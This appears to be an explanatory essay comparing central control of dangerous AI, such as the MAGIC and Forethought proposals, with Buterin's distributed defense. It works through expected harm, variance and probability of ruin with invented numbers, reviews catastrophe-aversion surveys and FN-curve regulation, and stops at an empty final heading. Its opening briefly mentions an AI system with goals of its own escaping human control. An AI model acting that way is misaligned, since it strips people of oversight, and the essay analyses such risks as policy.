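# Expected harm, variance or probability of ruin: how to compare central control of dangerous AI with distributed defense

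## Central control, distributed defense and the ways to score their failures

People worry that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be misused to design a biological weapon or break into computer networks on a large scale, that a system with goals of its own could escape human control, and that a sudden lead for one country could upset the balance of power and set off a war. Most proposals for dealing with these dangers have to decide early who should hold the dangerous capabilities. Under central control, one or a few bodies hold them or decide who may have them. Under distributed defense, many people, companies and states hold them, and many separate defenders limit the damage from misuse and accidents.

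Central control and distributed defense tend to fail differently. A central body may run for decades without serious trouble, but when it fails, there may be nobody outside it with the means to recover. Separate defenders regularly let some harm through and then repair the damage. The safer choice therefore depends on how one scores failures. Even if they agree on all the facts, a person who averages losses over all possible outcomes can prefer central control, while one who looks at the probability of losing everything at once prefers distributed defense. Flood engineers, nuclear regulators and investors had to choose between ways of scoring risk long before anyone applied them to AI.

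### The two arrangements

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is one of the most complete proposals for central control. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Under the plan, only a single international facility would be allowed to develop advanced AI, and member states would ban such work everywhere else. To enforce the ban, governments would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The plan targets computing power because training a large model takes many specialized chips, which are easier to find and count than data or algorithms. Governments would also control exports of advanced chips and the equipment that makes them. The facility would keep its sensitive systems off the internet and divide its scientists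 into separate compartments. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose a monopoly rather than the inspections others had called for because a system might improve quickly during training, and an audit of the finished model could then come too late.

A monopoly of this kind can fail through theft, carelessness or the ambitions of the people who run it. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that powerful models might leak by accident, and that research methods released from the facility might make the large models outside it much more capable. They also concede that computing power could become a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, as better algorithms let developers do more with less of it. A single government project without enough caution and security could damage national security more than the status quo does, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025).

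More recent plans try to build protections into the monopoly. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, sketches a project run by a coalition of democracies. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to carry ordinary decisions. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a system, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the project's data centers, and each country would keep one part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These measures should lower the chance that one party seizes the whole project, but they can't bring it to zero. The plan still lists concentration of power among its hesitations, and that was the main reason Forethought's *Should There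 Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) came down, very tentatively, against centralizing. Miotti, one of the three people behind MAGIC, now calls on governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, before another warning shot, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). A ban is still central control, because governments decide that nobody may have the capability.

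Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes a form of distributed defense in *d/acc* (2025), short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that are better at protecting than at harming, without handing more power to central authorities. He illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers get a software update that lets them detect the new virus, buildings already filter their air, and any modern medical facility can make the vaccine from open instructions within weeks. About 60% of people follow the basic advice, which is enough to make the outbreak die out in two months. Incidents still happen under distributed defense in this story, but the defenders keep them small. Buterin argues against central control because the center is often itself the source of risk. One of his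 examples is that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

The criticism that Buterin found most compelling came from the AI safety community. It argued that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, the world could fall into an irreversible trap before all these defenses are ready. In reply, he first proposes legal liability for users, deployers and developers of AI, and perhaps also for the owners of any equipment that an AI system hijacks. If that proved too weak, he would want to supplement distributed defense with a central way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large-scale AI hardware would carry a chip that lets it run only with new signatures each week from three major international bodies.

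Other proposals also mix central control and distributed defense. AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, delays superintelligence until 2040 and meanwhile makes all AI research public, so that dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* combines shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become with competition among many developers. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which treats AI as a "normal technology", is closer to distributed defense and makes resilience its main approach to catastrophic risks. Pure types are rare, but they make it easiest to see what each way of scoring does.

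### Three yardsticks

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, began by remarking that people cannot avoid risk, only choose between risks. They described a risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequences. A complete set would contain everything a decision-maker could want to know, but putting two long lists together does not show which is better. Most people who have to choose reduce each list to a single number, which always leaves out some of the information.

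Expected harm is the sum of all possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. If the possible losses are x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

Expected harm = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

A one-in-ten chance of losing 50 units and a certain loss of 5 both have an expected harm of 5. According to EncycloReader's copy of Wikipedia's article on risk, the statistician Abraham Wald defined risk as expected loss in 1939. Dutch planners adopted probability times magnitude as a measure of risk for their flood defenses in 1953, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted it in 1975.

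The theory behind this yardstick usually replaces losses with utilities, numbers that express how good or bad the decision-maker considers each outcome, and recommends the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, gives the two common reasons for following this rule: a person who does so can expect to do better in the long run, and the rule follows from some basic principles of rational preference. He also describes a consequence that many people dislike. If we call every outcome below some level of utility a catastrophe, a person who maximizes expected utility gives that threshold no special weight and cares about a catastrophe only as much as it changes the average. Cutting the chance of a catastrophe from 51% to 50% is therefore worth exactly as much to that person as cutting it from 1% to zero.

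Variance is the average squared distance of the loss from its expected value, a measure of spread. With E for the expected harm,

Variance = p₁(x₁ − E)² + p₂(x₂ − E)² + … + pₙ(xₙ − E)²

Because variance squares each loss's distance from the average, a loss 10 units away adds a hundred times as much as an equally likely loss 1 unit away. Treating variance as risk comes from finance, where Harry Markowitz applied it to portfolio returns in 1952. Variance doesn't measure how large the losses are on average, so an arrangement that destroyed exactly half of everything each year would have a variance of zero. It therefore makes sense only alongside some measure of the average, and few people would choose between two AI policies on variance alone.

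Probability of ruin is the chance that ruin occurs at least once within a stated period, where ruin means a loss that is total and cannot be reversed. If the chance of ruin is p in every year, independently of what happened before, then the chance of getting through T years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself T times, and

Probability of ruin within T years = 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the bare probability of an unwanted event as the oldest of the quantitative meanings of "risk". A Hoover Institution paper on risk analysis adds a time frame, defining risk as the probability that a system fails within a given period. The length of the period matters greatly, since a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 comes to 1% over a decade, 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Probability of ruin also leaves out any loss short of ruin, even the loss of 99 units out of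 100 if survivors could rebuild.

Whether a failure of central control can be reversed, or amounts to ruin, is also a matter of judgment, and depends partly on whether anyone can dissolve the central body afterwards. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. For an agreement to limit AI, Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for safely relaxing the limits, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Forethought's draft treaty for an international project is also temporary, to be replaced within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If provisions like these hold, members could correct some failures of central control, but the provisions may not hold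 against a body that already controls the most powerful technology in the world.

### The worked comparison

A small numerical example shows how much the comparison can depend on the measure used. Its numbers are all invented, so it can only show what follows from them. Nobody has the data to estimate the real ones. Stefánsson holds that for existential risk from AI we lack both precise probabilities and reliable comparisons between probabilities, and that experts who estimate the probability of human extinction would readily call their figure a guess.

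Suppose 100 units represent everything that could be lost. Central control has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing all 100 units, and otherwise loses nothing. Under distributed defense, an average of 10 incidents happen each year. Each causes a loss of 0.05 units, and the defenders repair the damage before it can build up. The incidents follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of independent events that occur at a steady average rate.

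The expected harm of central control is 0.001 × 100, or 0.1 units a year. For distributed defense it is 10 × 0.05, or 0.5 units a year. By this measure, central control is five times better.

Under central control, the loss is zero in 999 years out of 1,000, which is 0.1 below the expected value and adds almost nothing to the variance. In the remaining year the loss is 99.9 above the expected value, and 99.9² × 0.001 adds 9.98. The total variance is 9.99, or about 10. Under distributed defense, the number of incidents follows a Poisson distribution, so its variance equals its average, 10. Each incident causes a loss of 0.05, so the variance of the total loss is 10 × 0.05², or 0.025. By variance, distributed defense is now about 400 times better.

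The probability of ruin within a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, under central control and effectively zero under distributed defense. Under distributed defense, a year with 20 or more incidents, at least twice the average, occurs about once in three centuries and results in a loss of 1 unit or slightly more. Losing all 100 units in a single year would take 2,000 incidents.

People living under distributed defense would see around a thousand incidents in a century, with total losses of about 50 units. Under central control, they would have a nine in ten chance of seeing no loss over the same period. People with only that record to go on would probably conclude that central control was safer, but they would be wrong on two of the three measures.

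### Defenders who fail together

The zero for distributed defense assumes that no single event can defeat all the defenders, which its critics would dispute. A common-cause failure is one event that makes many separate defenders fail together. Suppose an attacker faces ten defenders, each of which misses one attack in ten. If they miss for unrelated reasons, an attack gets past all ten once in ten billion tries, but if they all run the same software and miss for the same reason, it gets past them once in ten tries. Nearly all the protection in the first case comes from the defenders' independence.

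Buterin describes a related route to ruin. He writes that where attacking is easier than defending, a decentralized world constantly risks catastrophe, or a protector who steps in and then stays in power permanently. He is warning people who want to spread AI widely without caring about defense, but the warning also applies to his own program until its defenses are finished.

If distributed defense has, in addition to its ordinary incidents, a common-cause failure that destroys all 100 units with a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000, its expected harm rises only from 0.5 to 0.52. But its variance rises about eightyfold, to 2.02, and its probability of ruin within a century rises from zero to 2%. It still does better than central control on variance and probability of ruin, though by much less than before.

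| Arrangement | Expected harm per year | Variance per year | Ruin within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central control | 0.1 | 9.99 | 9.5% |
| Distributed defense, no common-cause failure | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Distributed defense, common-cause failure 1 in 5,000 | 0.52 | 2.02 | 2.0% |
| Distributed defense, common-cause failure 1 in 1,000 | 0.6 | 10.015 | 9.5% |

At a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, distributed defense is no better than central control on any of the three measures. Its expected harm is six times as high, its variance is slightly higher, and its probability of ruin is the same. At any higher chance, distributed defense is worse on all three, so the choice of measure no longer affects which arrangement ranks better.

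Experience would be slow to reveal which row of the table applies. Even if the true chance of a common-cause failure, which defeats every defender at once, were 1 in 1,000 a year, a century would pass without one about nine times in ten. The defenders might handle a thousand or so ordinary incidents well in that century, but this would be very little evidence about their risk of a common-cause failure. An argument about that risk has to rest on how the defenses work, such as whether they share software or suppliers and whether a fast enough attack could outpace every repair crew.

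### What ruin costs

The other doubtful assumption is that ruin is a loss of 100 units. That figure covers everything that exists now, but ruin also takes away whatever would have come later, unlike a loss of 99 units that people can rebuild from. Let L be the total loss from ruin, including the present 100 units. L is 100 if the future is worth nothing and 200 if it is worth as much as the present.

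The expected harm of central control then becomes 0.001 × L. Distributed defense without common-cause failure stays at 0.5, since it never ends in ruin. The two are equal when L is 500, and above that distributed defense has the lower expected harm. Someone who thinks the future is worth more than four times everything that exists today would therefore reject central control on expected harm alone, even though central control had seemed five times better by that measure.

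With the 1 in 5,000 common-cause failure, distributed defense carries some of the cost of ruin too, and its expected harm is 0.5 + 0.0002 × L. The two sides are now equal when 0.0008 × L is 0.5, which puts the break-even value at 625. In general, if p is the yearly chance of ruin under central control and q the yearly chance under distributed defense, then

Break-even L = 0.5 ÷ (p − q)

The 0.5 in the numerator is the routine damage. If better everyday defenses halve it, the break-even value without common-cause failure falls from 500 to 250. The gap between p and q in the denominator has a larger effect. For distributed defense to have the lower expected harm, L must exceed 1,000 when q is 1 in 2,000, and 2,500 when q is 1 in 1,250. As q approaches p, the required value grows without limit, and once q equals or exceeds p, no value of L is high enough. If q exceeds p, placing a higher value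 on the future strengthens the case for central control.

At L = 100,000, central control has an expected harm of 100 units a year, and distributed defense with the 1 in 5,000 failure has 20.5. Only half a unit of that 20.5 is routine harm, so the ratio between the two totals is close to five to one, the ratio between their yearly chances of ruin. Anyone who values the future highly enough will therefore get the same ranking from expected harm as from the probability of ruin, unless the two chances are almost equal.

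Much of the disagreement over which measure to use is therefore about L, p and q. People who favor expected harm and people who favor probability of ruin may simply disagree about how bad an irreversible loss would be. The critics who warned Buterin of an irreversible trap were in effect saying that q is large, because the defenses would not be ready in time and would all fail together. Buterin's reply that the center is often the source of the risk is a claim about p. Hausenloy and colleagues need p to be small, which is why so much of their proposal concerns the security of one building. In principle, evidence can inform estimates of p and q, and argument can inform estimates of L. But two people could agree on all three numbers and still disagree about the measure, if one of them minds a single enormous loss more than many small losses with the same expected total.

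## One accident that kills many, or many that kill few

Suppose a village of 100 people must live with one of two dangers. The first has a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone and otherwise does no harm. The second is certain to kill one villager, chosen by lottery. Either way, the expected number of deaths is one and each villager has a 1% risk of dying, so neither expected harm nor self-interest is a reason to prefer one danger to the other. The variance, however, is 99 for the first danger and zero for the second. Someone who prefers the lottery must think either that variance is bad in itself or that losing the whole village is worse than 100 separate deaths. Only the first view makes variance a reason to avoid central control of AI.

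### Spread at equal expected harm

A mean-preserving spread makes losses more extreme while leaving expected harm the same. The village lottery becomes the all-or-nothing danger when 99% of the probability of a single death moves to zero deaths and 1% moves to 100, which keeps the average at one. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call the more spread-out of two such distributions the more catastrophic. A person who prefers the less spread-out distribution is catastrophe averse, one who prefers the more spread-out is catastrophe accepting, and one who is indifferent is catastrophe neutral. In this technical sense, even a risk to two people can be more catastrophic than another.

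Their formal test uses concave scoring functions, in which each further death lowers the score by at least as much as the one before. For example, if the score is minus the square of the number of deaths, the lottery scores −1. The all-or-nothing danger averages −100, because it has a 1% chance of killing 100 people, which would score −10,000. One distribution of deaths is more catastrophic than another if every concave function gives it a lower or equal average score.

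A more catastrophic distribution always has a higher variance, but the reverse is not always true. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) gives an example with three people and an average of 1.5 deaths. One hazard kills nobody with probability 1/16, one person with probability 8/16, two people with probability 5/16 and all three with probability 2/16. The other kills two people with probability 12/16 and otherwise nobody. The second hazard has the higher variance, 0.75 against 0.625, yet only the first can kill everyone. A person who mainly wanted somebody to survive would therefore choose the second.

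### Equal risks can mean more spread

Most people also want risks to fall evenly on individuals. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that this wish conflicts with catastrophe aversion. The proof starts with one person who dies with probability p. That person adds 1 to the death toll with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the average is p. Because 1 squared is 1 and 0 squared is 0, the average of the square is also p. The variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average, or p − p², which equals p(1 − p). It is largest at a risk of 50% and falls to zero when death or survival is certain. If people's risks are independent, their variances add up:

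Variance of deaths = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)

Suppose two people face independent risks of death, with one death expected in total. If one is sure to die and the other is safe, exactly one dies and the variance in the number of deaths is zero. If each has a 50% risk, the variance is 0.5, because both die a quarter of the time and both live a quarter of the time. More generally, if the two risks are m + t and m − t, the variance is 2m(1 − m) − 2t², so narrowing the gap without changing the expected total increases the variance. The same is true of any two people in a larger group, since the others' contributions to the variance don't change. Anyone who prefers equal risks must therefore accept more variance in the number of deaths.

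The village lottery avoids this conflict because every villager has the same 1% risk and the variance is still zero. This is possible only because the villagers' risks are not independent, as picking one person spares the other 99.

| What happens to the 100 villagers | Risk to each person | Expected deaths | Variance | Chance that all die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known person dies | 100% for one, 0 for the rest | 1 | 0 | 0 |
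| A lottery picks one person | 1% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each person faces a separate 1% risk | 1% | 1 | 0.99 | effectively 0 |
| One event kills all or none | 1% | 1 | 99 | 1% |

Moving from one known victim to separate, equal risks for everyone raises the variance by only 0.99. Making everyone's survival depend on a single event raises it by another 98. So in a group of this size, the connection between people's risks affects the variance far more than whether those risks are equal.

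Bernard and colleagues extended Keeney's result to risks that are not independent. For two people, equalizing the risks makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic if the correlation between them stays the same or rises, but a large enough fall in correlation can reverse the effect. In one of their examples, a better car navigation system makes accident risks more equal by compensating for differences in driving skill, but a software bug could make it fail in every car on the same day. A single product for defending against AI threats could likewise help the weakest defenders most while exposing all defenders to a common-cause failure.

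### Sharing the same fate

People who face equal risks can still have unequal outcomes. Suppose one coin toss either kills two people or spares both, while another always kills exactly one of them, with heads or tails deciding which. Under either toss, each person has a 50% risk of dying and the expected number of deaths is one. A catastrophe-averse person prefers the second toss. Someone who wants equal outcomes prefers the first because it never leaves one person dead and the other alive, though this standard also counts the death of both as perfectly equal.

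*Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2008) describes the same choice facing the skipper of a sinking boat with four passengers and a lifeboat built for two. The skipper can draw lots for the seats, so that exactly two passengers die, or let all four board and accept a 50% chance that the lifeboat sinks with everyone aboard. Gajdos and colleagues think either choice is defensible, depending on whether society cares more about avoiding catastrophes or about sharing a common fate.

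The preference for a common fate is easiest to understand in a family. In an example that Rheinberger and Treich take from the economist Thomas Schelling, a family of four must fly, knowing that one of four aircraft is defective but not which one. Flying together rather than separately leaves each person's risk unchanged and nearly removes the chance that some will have to mourn the others.

The US President and Vice President travel on separate planes. If each flight had a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing, flying together would kill both of them once in 10,000 trips, while flying separately would kill both once in 100 million. But separate flights would nearly double the chance of losing at least one of them. The expected number of deaths is the same either way, so the rule must exist because the country needs somebody left to take over.

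### What people choose in surveys

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept much more total harm from many small accidents than from rare, severe ones. Regulators have since written stricter limits for large accidents into law. But when researchers asked people directly, most were not catastrophe averse. Of the 19 survey results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 point to catastrophe acceptance, three point to aversion, and three are mixed.

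Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students in 1984 whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, although reducing the large accidents would have cut the expected number of deaths by 10%. In 1995 Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground. Only 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, and 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When allocating a safety budget, 23% preferred to spend it on preventing large accidents.

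*Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott, 1982) is one of the three studies that found aversion. It asked 118 people whether society should sacrifice one unidentified person to save 99 others, or let all 100 face independent risks of 1 in 100. Of the 118, 100 approved of the sacrifice. But when Keller and Sarin later tried to replicate the study, 42 of their 53 participants preferred the independent risks. The scenario is also a poor test of attitudes to disaster, because with independent risks two or more people die about 26% of the time, but a very large death toll is practically impossible.

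Keller and Sarin's best-known problem has a similar weakness. A public health officer has too little serum for 100 islanders who may catch a fatal disease. Giving everyone the same dose leaves each islander with a 10% chance of dying. Giving the whole supply to the 50 northerners lowers their risk to 5% and leaves the 50 southerners at 15%. The expected number of deaths is ten either way. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses, the more catastrophic option. However, the variance in deaths is 9 with equal doses and 8.75 with unequal ones, so participants could choose fairness with almost no increase in variance.

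The mixed results show how much the wording matters. Tversky and Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people and offered a choice of two programs. Under the first, 400 people would certainly die and 200 would live. The second was a gamble, with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. 78% of people took the gamble when the programs were described only by deaths, but 72% took the certain outcome when they were described only by lives saved. Druckman later stated both the deaths and the lives saved for each program, and 43% took the certain outcome.

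Experts may also differ from the public. In a Swedish study of traffic safety by Carlsson and colleagues, the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents that each kill one person. Among public administrators, about 40% preferred to prevent large accidents, about 40% small ones, and the rest had no preference. Hubert and colleagues found strong catastrophe aversion among 22 senior French officials, but they were responsible for local safety and may have had other constraints in mind.

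All these choices were hypothetical, and few participants had ever had to decide as a government would. Most of the questions put fewer than 1,000 people at risk. Some put tens of thousands at risk, and one set by Sunstein put 200 million at risk, about two-thirds of the US population at the time. Even then, a third of the country and the rest of the world would be left to rebuild. The surveys are therefore good evidence of how people judge accidents such as train crashes, but very weak evidence of how they would judge the loss of a civilization.

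### Why people accept the larger accident

Rheinberger and Treich think fairness may be the most important explanation. People dislike condemning particular individuals while others are spared, and a more catastrophic risk usually leads to more equal outcomes. Keller and Sarin also asked their participants which option was fairer, and the answers matched the participants' choices almost perfectly.

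Another explanation is psychophysical numbing, the tendency to feel each additional death less as the total grows. If an accident with 1,000 deaths doesn't feel ten times as bad as one with 100, preventing ten of the smaller accidents will seem more worthwhile than preventing the large one. People's views of who is responsible may also matter. Participants in a study by Rheinberger said they would hold the authorities accountable for repeated small accidents but regarded rare large ones as random events.

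The type of hazard matters too. Itaoka and colleagues found catastrophe aversion when they asked about nuclear accidents, which people dread and cannot control. Rheinberger found the opposite for road accidents, an everyday danger that drivers can largely control. People tend to overweight small probabilities in choices about money, and the same tendency should have made them more averse to rare disasters. Rheinberger and Treich suspect that other psychological effects were stronger.

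These explanations are not equally good guides to policy. Fairness is a real moral consideration, but it would be an odd reason to prefer a disaster that leaves no survivors, since nobody would remain to be treated unfairly. Numbing is a limit on what people can feel, and it is probably strongest for the largest losses. If numbing explains much of the survey evidence, that evidence is a poor guide to how much a government should do to prevent the end of a civilization.

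### Saving the most lives

Some arguments against catastrophe aversion don't rely on surveys. Lichtenstein and colleagues, quoted in Linnerooth-Buyer's *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (1993), argue that officials have a moral obligation to save as many lives as possible. On this view, two options with the same expected number of deaths are equally good, however the deaths are spread. Zeckhauser and Viscusi took a similar view and thought that governments spent too much on rare disasters and too little on common causes of death such as smoking and car accidents.

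This is a serious objection, because catastrophe aversion can increase the expected number of deaths. Suppose an official scores outcomes by the square of the number of deaths and picks the option with the lowest expected score. A 1% chance of 100 deaths scores the same as ten certain deaths, so the official would let nine people die for certain to avoid a gamble that kills one person on average.

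Standard economic methods don't support the official either. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, found that neither ordinary cost-benefit analysis nor plain utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, is catastrophe averse. A utilitarian can become catastrophe averse by applying a concave function to the total welfare in each possible outcome. But Rheinberger and Treich point out that under such methods, the evaluation of a policy can depend on the welfare of people it doesn't affect, which many scholars consider a flaw.

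Linnerooth-Buyer defends a different objection to large accidents. She compares 1,000 people who each face a separate 1 in 1,000 risk of death with a single event that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing them all. A person might dislike the single event because of the number of deaths, or because one draw decides for everyone and nobody can influence it. She thinks the objection about control may be easier to defend ethically, since it does not value a life more when many others are lost with it. It could also apply to central control of AI, where a few people would make decisions that affect everyone else. But this objection is about who decides, so it would apply even if the variance were low.

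The better reply to Lichtenstein and colleagues is that a large enough disaster damages society as well as killing people. Rheinberger and Treich observe that extreme events can destroy the institutions that normally deal with losses. Courts would probably not be working after a large asteroid impact, and the Maldives could not fully insure themselves against the sinking of their islands. Stefánsson likewise argues that Keeney's definition is plausible only if "fatalities" means something as broad as the total loss of welfare, because some losses destabilize the social order much more than others.

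Once we count these effects, the village's two dangers no longer have the same expected harm. The death of all 100 people also ends the community, and that loss, like the lost future in the worked comparison, can make the all-or-nothing danger worse even for someone who doesn't mind variance. This reply works only when a disaster kills everyone or is too large for the survivors to recover from. A train crash that kills 30 people leaves the hospitals and the government intact, so the reply gives no reason to reject the answers about the London Underground.

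### Spread and recovery in the worked comparison

In the worked comparison, central control has an expected harm of 0.1 units a year and distributed defense 0.5, so catastrophe aversion in the strict sense doesn't apply. If the defenders could cut the loss from each incident from 0.05 units to 0.01, both arrangements would have an expected harm of 0.1 and it would apply. Anyone even slightly catastrophe averse would then choose distributed defense, because central control loses either everything or nothing, which is the widest possible spread for that average.

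With the original numbers, distributed defense has five times the expected harm of central control, so only a strong enough dislike of spread would justify choosing it. Several of the researchers in the review score a loss by raising it to a power, with a power above 1 representing aversion to catastrophe and one below 1 representing acceptance of it. If each year's total loss is scored this way, leaving out common-cause failures and the value of the future, the two arrangements tie at a power of about 1.3. In the village, someone with that attitude would accept nearly three certain deaths to avoid a 1% chance of losing all 100 people. Rheinberger's study of road accidents estimated the power at 0.84, which would make central control more than eleven times better instead of five. Supporters of distributed defense therefore cannot simply assume that the public shares their dislike of spread,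 although an estimate from road accidents should not set AI policy.

Variance alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer distributed defense. It could decide the matter if both approaches had the same expected harm, but nobody can establish that for AI. Stefánsson notes that Keeney's definition needs precise probabilities, and that without them we cannot even use it to judge whether the risk from AI counts as catastrophic.

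The possibility that nobody could rebuild is a stronger reason than variance to avoid a single large accident. Imagine two versions of central control with the same yearly chance of a failure that destroys all 100 units. After one version fails, a few survivors still have the knowledge and equipment to rebuild within a generation, but after the other fails, nobody does. The variance of the immediate loss is identical, yet almost everyone would prefer the first version, even someone indifferent to variance. The argument for distributed defense should therefore rest on whether enough people and institutions would survive its worst failure to rebuild, which a common-cause failure could prevent.

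Governments could improve central control by applying the same reasoning that puts the President and Vice President on separate planes. They could keep some trained people, records and computing equipment beyond the central body's reach, so that others could rebuild if it failed. However, dangerous capabilities could then leak from more places.

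## Legal limits on large accidents, from chemical plants to AI

Some safety regulators are averse to large accidents, although most people in the surveys were not. Dutch officials wrote guidelines that require an accident that could kill hundreds of people to be far rarer than one that could kill ten, and British officials set a limit for accidents that kill 50 or more. California and New York have since put a similar threshold in their AI laws, but neither state specifies how rare a catastrophe must be.

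### Drawing a line for large accidents

An FN-curve shows, for each number of deaths N, the yearly frequency F of accidents at a hazardous site that kill N or more people. Suppose a plant has a leak that kills 10 people once in 100,000 years on average, and an explosion that kills 200 people once in 10 million years. The yearly frequency of accidents with 10 or more deaths is the sum of the two, or 1.01 in 100,000. For any N from 11 to 200, F is 1 in 10 million, and above 200 it is zero. The curve never rises as N grows, because accidents that kill 100 or more people are also counted among those that kill 10 or more.

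A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph, and a site fails if its curve goes above the line at any point. Staatsblad's *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2004), a Dutch decree on sites that handle dangerous substances, gives three points of the Netherlands' line, all of which fit F = 0.001 ÷ N².

| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly chance under the Dutch guideline | Expected deaths a year at that chance |
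|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |

The last column assumes that the accident kills exactly 10, 100 or 1,000 people. Because the formula squares N, an accident ten times larger must be a hundred times rarer, so the expected number of deaths must fall tenfold at each step. A line neutral about accident size would keep that number constant. Høj explains in *F-N Criterion lines* that such a line has a slope of 1 on logarithmic scales, because F × N is then the same at every point. The Dutch line has a slope of 2.

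The British Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set a limit at a single point, treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The Dutch line is 500 times stricter at that point, allowing a chance of only 1 in 2.5 million a year. But the British limit marks where risk becomes intolerable, while the Dutch line is a guide for local decisions.

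### How binding the limits are

The Dutch line for group risk was only an "orientation value", and municipalities had some freedom to depart from it, according to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a note for local officials. The binding rule protects individuals. It bans homes where a person who was always present and unprotected would have more than a 1 in 1 million chance a year of dying in an accident. Under the 2004 decree, an authority that approved a site or new buildings nearby had to compare the group risk with the three points and explain its decision. It also had to consider how to reduce the risk, how to fight a disaster and whether people nearby could get to safety.

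The Netherlands replaced this system on 1 January 2024, when its *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2024) took effect. Authorities must still take account of the chance that ten or more people die, but the law no longer prescribes an FN-curve, as NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* explains. Instead, planners work with "attention areas", the zones around a hazard where a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could kill people indoors. An evaluation had found that FN-curves did not match how administrators and citizens thought about risk, and planners often discussed safety too late to change a design. Some provinces have kept the old approach in their own policies. South Holland's new rules, for example, set an orientation value, according to the province's *Overzicht verschillen huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels*.

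Britain has also been reluctant to enforce its limit. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, inspectors do not force companies to reduce risks that are a concern only because many people could die in one accident. Companies should take cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily, and larger improvements can wait until old equipment needs replacing.

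### What is wrong with the lines

Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that limit lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions.

Two invented plants show how a line can give an unreasonable result. Plant A can have only one kind of accident, which would kill 100 people and has a 1.1 in 10 million chance of happening each year. That is 10% above the Dutch line, so plant A fails. Plant B can have accidents that kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people, and its curve is 10% below the line at all three points, so it passes. But plant B's expected deaths are nine times plant A's, and its worst accident would kill ten times as many people.

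Aversion to large accidents cannot explain this result. If we score each accident by the square of the number of deaths, plant B is still 2.4 times worse, and it remains worse whatever power we raise the deaths to. The test goes wrong because it depends only on the point where a curve comes closest to the limit or exceeds it by most. Plant B comes close to the limit at every accident size, but the test doesn't add up those risks.

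The inconsistency is easiest to see when only a site's registration changes. Suppose a site has two tanks, each with a yearly chance of 0.8 in 10 million of an accident that kills 100 people. Together they have a chance of 1.6 in 10 million, which is above the Dutch line. If the owner registers each tank as a separate site, both pass, even though the neighbors are in as much danger as before.

Similarly, the Dutch calculate group risk for roads, railways and pipelines per kilometer, so a 100-kilometer route can stay below the line at every kilometer while its total risk is far above what a single site could have.

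Evans and Verlander argue that regulators should minimize expected disutility instead. This works like expected harm, except that a regulator who especially dislikes large accidents can give them more than proportional weight, for example by squaring the number of deaths. The two tanks then have the same total score whether they count as one site or two, and plant A scores better than plant B.

The method works because it compares the total harm of different options. If a regulator used it to set a maximum score for each site, owners could get around that limit by dividing their sites too.

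### The case for keeping a line

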